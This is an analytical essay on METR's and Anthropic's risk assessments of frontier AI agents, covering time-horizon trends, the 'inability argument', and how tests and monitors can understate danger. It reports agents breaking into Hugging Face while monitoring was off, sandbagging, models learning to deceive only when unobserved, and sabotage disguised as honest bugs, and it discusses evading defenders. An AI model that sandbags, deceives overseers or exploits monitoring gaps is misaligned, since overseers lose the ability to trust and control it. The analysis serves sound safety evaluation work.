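Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

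In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic already seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that its August statement had been wrong. A forecast is still a sensible basis for a warning threshold, because if Anthropic had waited until everyone agreed on how much current models speed up research, the next models might already have been speeding it up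 more.

### Could the time-horizon trend bend?

Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated AI research could make time horizons grow faster than the trend they had measured. Horizons have since grown faster, but AI help can't explain much of the faster growth in 2024, when agents could do only short tasks. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

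The published horizons don't clearly show a second bend either. If progress had doubled in speed since October 2025, the doubling time might have fallen from about 100 days to about 50. METR's November figure was still about 110 days. This is only weak evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the tasks changed during the year and the horizons come from public models. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include its unreleased models.

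Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing power. After that, developers can't increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending.

The table compares three possible paths from a 27-hour horizon, each starting with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Ten doublings would bring the horizon to about 14 years of human work.

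| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 167 hours | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.7 months | 23 months |
| The same time | 9.5 months | 36 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 10.3 months | 57 months |

On the fastest path, any number of doublings would fit within 36 months, so something would eventually have to interrupt the pattern. But the three paths would reach the one-month marker less than two months apart, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's measurements. The time-horizon graph may therefore not show whether AI is speeding up its own development until the difference is already large.

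## Do failures at messy work make these systems safe?

Agents that can't be trusted with an ordinary office project might seem unlikely to carry out a catastrophe. This is a version of the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. The argument has three steps:

- Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
- Tests show that the model falls well short of that ability.
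- The model therefore can't cause the harm, whatever its aims and whoever is using it.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's motives or on safeguards. A rough formula shows why that matters:

risk = (chance of an attempt) × (chance that the model is able to succeed) × (chance that nobody stops it)

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to succeed, the risk is tiny even if it is certain to try and nobody is watching. If better models raise that chance to one in ten, the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that nobody is watching must become 100,000 times smaller to keep the risk the same. These numbers are invented, but whenever a model gains an ability it clearly lacked before, keeping the risk the same requires a large reduction in the other two factors.

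Time horizons made the argument easier to use because evaluators could measure how far a model was from a worrying level and extend the trend to future models.

### How METR judged GPT-5 and Codex-Max

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In November it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for coding, and measured 2 hours 42 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded both times that further development along the existing trend was unlikely to be dangerous in two ways, which it sees as precursors to AI systems taking over from humanity:

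- **Automated AI research.** METR's level of concern was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise causes a very rapid jump in AI abilities.
- **Rogue replication.** This is METR's name for escape, which includes getting and keeping the necessary resources and evading shutdown.

The GPT-5 evaluation also considered sabotage inside an AI company. METR left this out of the Codex-Max evaluation because it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer. The Codex-Max evaluation didn't cover misuse either, so its low-risk verdict doesn't apply to use of the model for hacking or biological weapons.

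METR allowed a margin for future models. For GPT-5, this was a further improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later decided that this was somewhat circular, because the conclusion of low risk held only if the next model wasn't much more capable, and people needed to know whether it would be. For Codex-Max, METR instead set the margin at six months of further development.

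METR combined many plausible growth rates with many plausible starting horizons to estimate how capable OpenAI's models might be by April 2026. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. Only one projection in 40 exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most other reasonable methods would give a limit below 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

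METR's reasoning about automated research depended on how much supervision agents need. If reading and correcting an agent's code takes more than a tenth of the time it would take to write the code by hand, the speedup is less than tenfold, however fast the agent works. A larger speedup would require agents that need hardly any checking. But METR expected 80% horizons to be about four times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent with a 20-hour 50% horizon would still fail a fifth of the time on five-hour tasks.

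METR pointed out that to escape, an agent would have to outwit fraud investigators and the police. Its argument also relied on agents' weakness at messy work. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated test results as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in the real world.

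The forecast held up well for its six months. The longest horizon METR had measured by February 2026 was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, exceeds the 20-hour limit, so the argument METR made for Codex-Max doesn't cover the newer models. This doesn't show that they can escape or automate research, since METR never said that 20 hours would be enough.

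Even for Codex-Max, the inability argument covered only some harms. OpenAI judged that the model did not reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, but treated it as High in biology and released it with the matching safeguards.

### Less room for the argument in 2026

Anthropic used the inability argument in February 2026, when it reported that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A lack of such reports is useful evidence about a model that many people have tried, but not about one that only the developer's staff can use.

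By June, METR's tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, even though the preliminary evaluation used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It reported weaknesses typical of messy work. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it misjudged which measures of success and which information mattered.

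In September, METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from the developer, Anthropic, along with what METR knew about earlier models. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. A company has far more evidence about its models than an outsider can collect in ten working days, but it also has an interest in the result.

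Anthropic had by then become slightly less confident about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from models tampering with organisations' systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", because of the break-ins during its security tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment occurred.

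In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

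The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors, because it depends mostly on a limit that better models will remove.

### Which harms are messy?

Agents' weakness at messy work makes a harm less likely if causing that harm requires work that is messy in the same way. The table gives ratings of how much each of six features of messy work currently protects against each of four harms. These ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured the protection directly.

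| Feature of messy work | Finding software flaws | Long covert intrusion | Making a biological weapon | Sabotage inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear success | Little: an attack on a test copy works or it doesn't | Some: access is obvious, but being noticed isn't | Strong: a faulty batch can look like a good one | Some: the effects may take months to appear |
| Opponents | Little: a private copy has no defenders | Strong, if someone is watching | Some: suppliers and police can intervene | Strong, if someone is watching |
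| Scarce resources | Little: attempts are cheap | Little: computing is cheap | Strong: materials, equipment and practised hands | Little: the company pays for the computers |
| Costly mistakes | Little: a crashed program restarts | Strong: one alarm can end the attack | Strong: a mistake can injure someone or attract attention | Some: a planted flaw can pass for an ordinary bug |
| Changing conditions | Little: the copy stays the same | Some: staff change passwords and systems | Little: a known procedure stays the same | Some: colleagues may rewrite the code |
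| Missing context | Little: much of it is in the code | Some: agents can explore the network | Strong for novices, weaker for trained biologists | Some: agents already work on internal code |

The study of desktop programs found that agents recover poorly from mistakes when nothing around them shows that something went wrong. This weakness hardly matters when an agent is looking for software flaws, because success is obvious. An agent breaking in can also tell when a password works, but it gets no message when a security guard becomes suspicious. An agent planting a flaw could check that it passes the company's tests, but perhaps not whether it will affect the next model.

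The best reason to think that long covert intrusions are still difficult for AI agents is that defenders try to detect them. GPT-6 Astra was much worse at evading detection than at attacking networks, and nobody was watching AISI's hardest simulated network. This protection disappears when defenders aren't paying attention. OpenAI's agents were bad at hiding from people, but they broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI wasn't using its monitoring system. An agent's weakness against opponents matters less with a biological weapon, because deceiving suppliers and avoiding the police falls mostly to the human user.

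Scarcity protects mainly against biological weapons, because the other three harms require little besides computing power. That protection comes from the physical work involved and depends little on how well the agent plans around a shortage.

A single error can expose an intruder, so an intruder can't rely on repeated attempts as someone attacking a private copy of the target system can. But agents' failures at ordinary work can make sabotage more dangerous by helping to hide it. Even changes that pass automatic tests often contain honest mistakes, so a reviewer who finds a harmful flaw has little reason to suspect that it was deliberate.

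The evidence on changing conditions is the thinnest, because METR's original test environments didn't change on their own and AISI's network had no real users. An intrusion lasting months would have to survive new software and new passwords, and a planted flaw would have to survive other people's edits. Agents may find this hard, but no result described so far shows how hard. A company can also make a stolen password useless by changing it regularly, however well agents adapt.

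Missing context seems to hinder agents working on private company code, but an agent looking for flaws in an open-source program can read the whole program. An agent on an unfamiliar network has to explore it, which the two Astra models did successfully. Agents inside an AI company may already have access to its code and tools, although OpenAI's figures suggest that they still often need help with them.

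An attacker also doesn't need to write maintainable code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times shorter when METR judged its work by maintainers' decisions instead of automatic tests. Part of that drop was due to clumsy code or neglected project conventions, which don't matter in an exploit used once. If the whole sixfold reduction were irrelevant to attackers, applying it to hacking would make forecasts of dangerous abilities about nine months too late at the current pace of growth. The nine months are only an illustration, because the sixfold figure is unstable.

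All six ratings for finding software flaws are "little", so agents' failures at office work offer almost no reassurance there. For covert intrusion and sabotage, the strongest protection depends on people noticing. The argument that agents are too incapable to be dangerous is most convincing for biological weapons, but largely because agents can't do the laboratory work.

### Why tests may understate what a model can do

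The inability argument also needs tests that reveal a model's full ability. If a model fails a test, the cause may be the set-up.

The scaffold (the program around the model) can greatly affect measured performance. METR also tried Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and estimated a horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's standard scaffold. An evaluator who had used only the Codex scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model on these tasks. METR thought a better scaffold was unlikely to change its conclusions, but no evaluator can test every scaffold.

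Small token budgets can hide ability too. METR allowed Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. But a limit of 2.5 million tokens prevented GPT-5.5 from solving one of AISI's longest hacking tasks. A budget large enough for one kind of task may be far too small for another, and a state or a wealthy criminal group could spend more than an evaluator.

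Faulty tasks and the scoring of cheating also affect the result. When METR excluded seven tasks with apparent faults, Codex-Max's horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. When it also counted successful cheating as success, the horizon reached 5 hours 15 minutes, with a margin of error up to 17.4 hours. METR reasonably counted cheating as failure, because the model had not done the work. But someone worried about what an agent can achieve by breaking rules may want both figures.

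Public results may also lag behind the models that companies use internally. Horizons now double about every 110 days, so METR's 60-day allowance for this lag corresponds to a horizon about 46% longer. The lag matters most for sabotage and automated research, which can happen before a release. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

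A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR thought Codex-Max could identify METR's tasks fairly easily, but its review of the written reasoning from 81 runs found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. An AI monitor did part of that review. It had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, but in those examples the reasoning revealed the plan, so a model that underperformed without writing about it might go unnoticed.

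METR also argued that Codex-Max was too unreliable for sophisticated deception. This is partly circular, because the evidence of unreliability came from tests on which the model might have been underperforming. Better evidence is that the test results agreed with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training. OpenAI also told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, but METR did not check this independently. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) had already warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

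The effects of these problems can't all be added together, and some tests overstate ability because real work is messier than the test tasks. For a safety argument, though, the direction of the error matters, because a company that overestimates an agent may waste money on unnecessary precautions, while one that underestimates it may leave out precautions it needs.

### What has to replace the argument

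Once a model might be able to cause a given harm, its developer needs evidence about the other two parts of the risk formula, which are whether an attempt is likely and whether somebody would stop it. For loss of control, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research.

Evidence about alignment should help show whether an agent would attempt serious harm. METR recommends studying incidents inside the company and checking whether training could have suppressed signs of something worse. If developers penalise every visible act of deception, for example, a model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive only when nobody will notice. Fewer incidents would then be weak evidence of better motives. METR has begun rating incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's intentions and how deceptive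 it was (METR, 2026).

Control means that an agent couldn't get away with serious harm even if it tried. A developer can test this by having an agent attempt a forbidden side task while another system monitors for it. METR was working on a prototype of such a test in January 2026. The result depends on the whole setup, including the agent's permissions, the monitor and how quickly staff respond. Even a good monitor can't prevent harm if the company switches it off for the riskiest runs, or if the damage is done before anyone reads the alert.

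The pace of AI research determines how long an assessment stays valid. In six months, horizons become about 1.8 times as long at METR's old doubling time of 207 days, but about 3.2 times as long at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A developer whose models improve faster needs a larger margin or more frequent assessments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of this kind, which assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders need far more access for such a study than for a test of a finished model, because they have to see the company's incidents, monitoring and internal use of AI. If a company can't provide convincing evidence on these points, it can still reduce the risk by giving its agents fewer permissions or shorter unsupervised runs.

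For misuse, the replacement has to include safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, limits on who can use it, and checks on what users do with it. These measures have to withstand people trying to defeat them. They are much less useful for open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. The remaining protection against those users has to come from outside the model, through fixing software vulnerabilities, monitoring networks and controlling biological materials.
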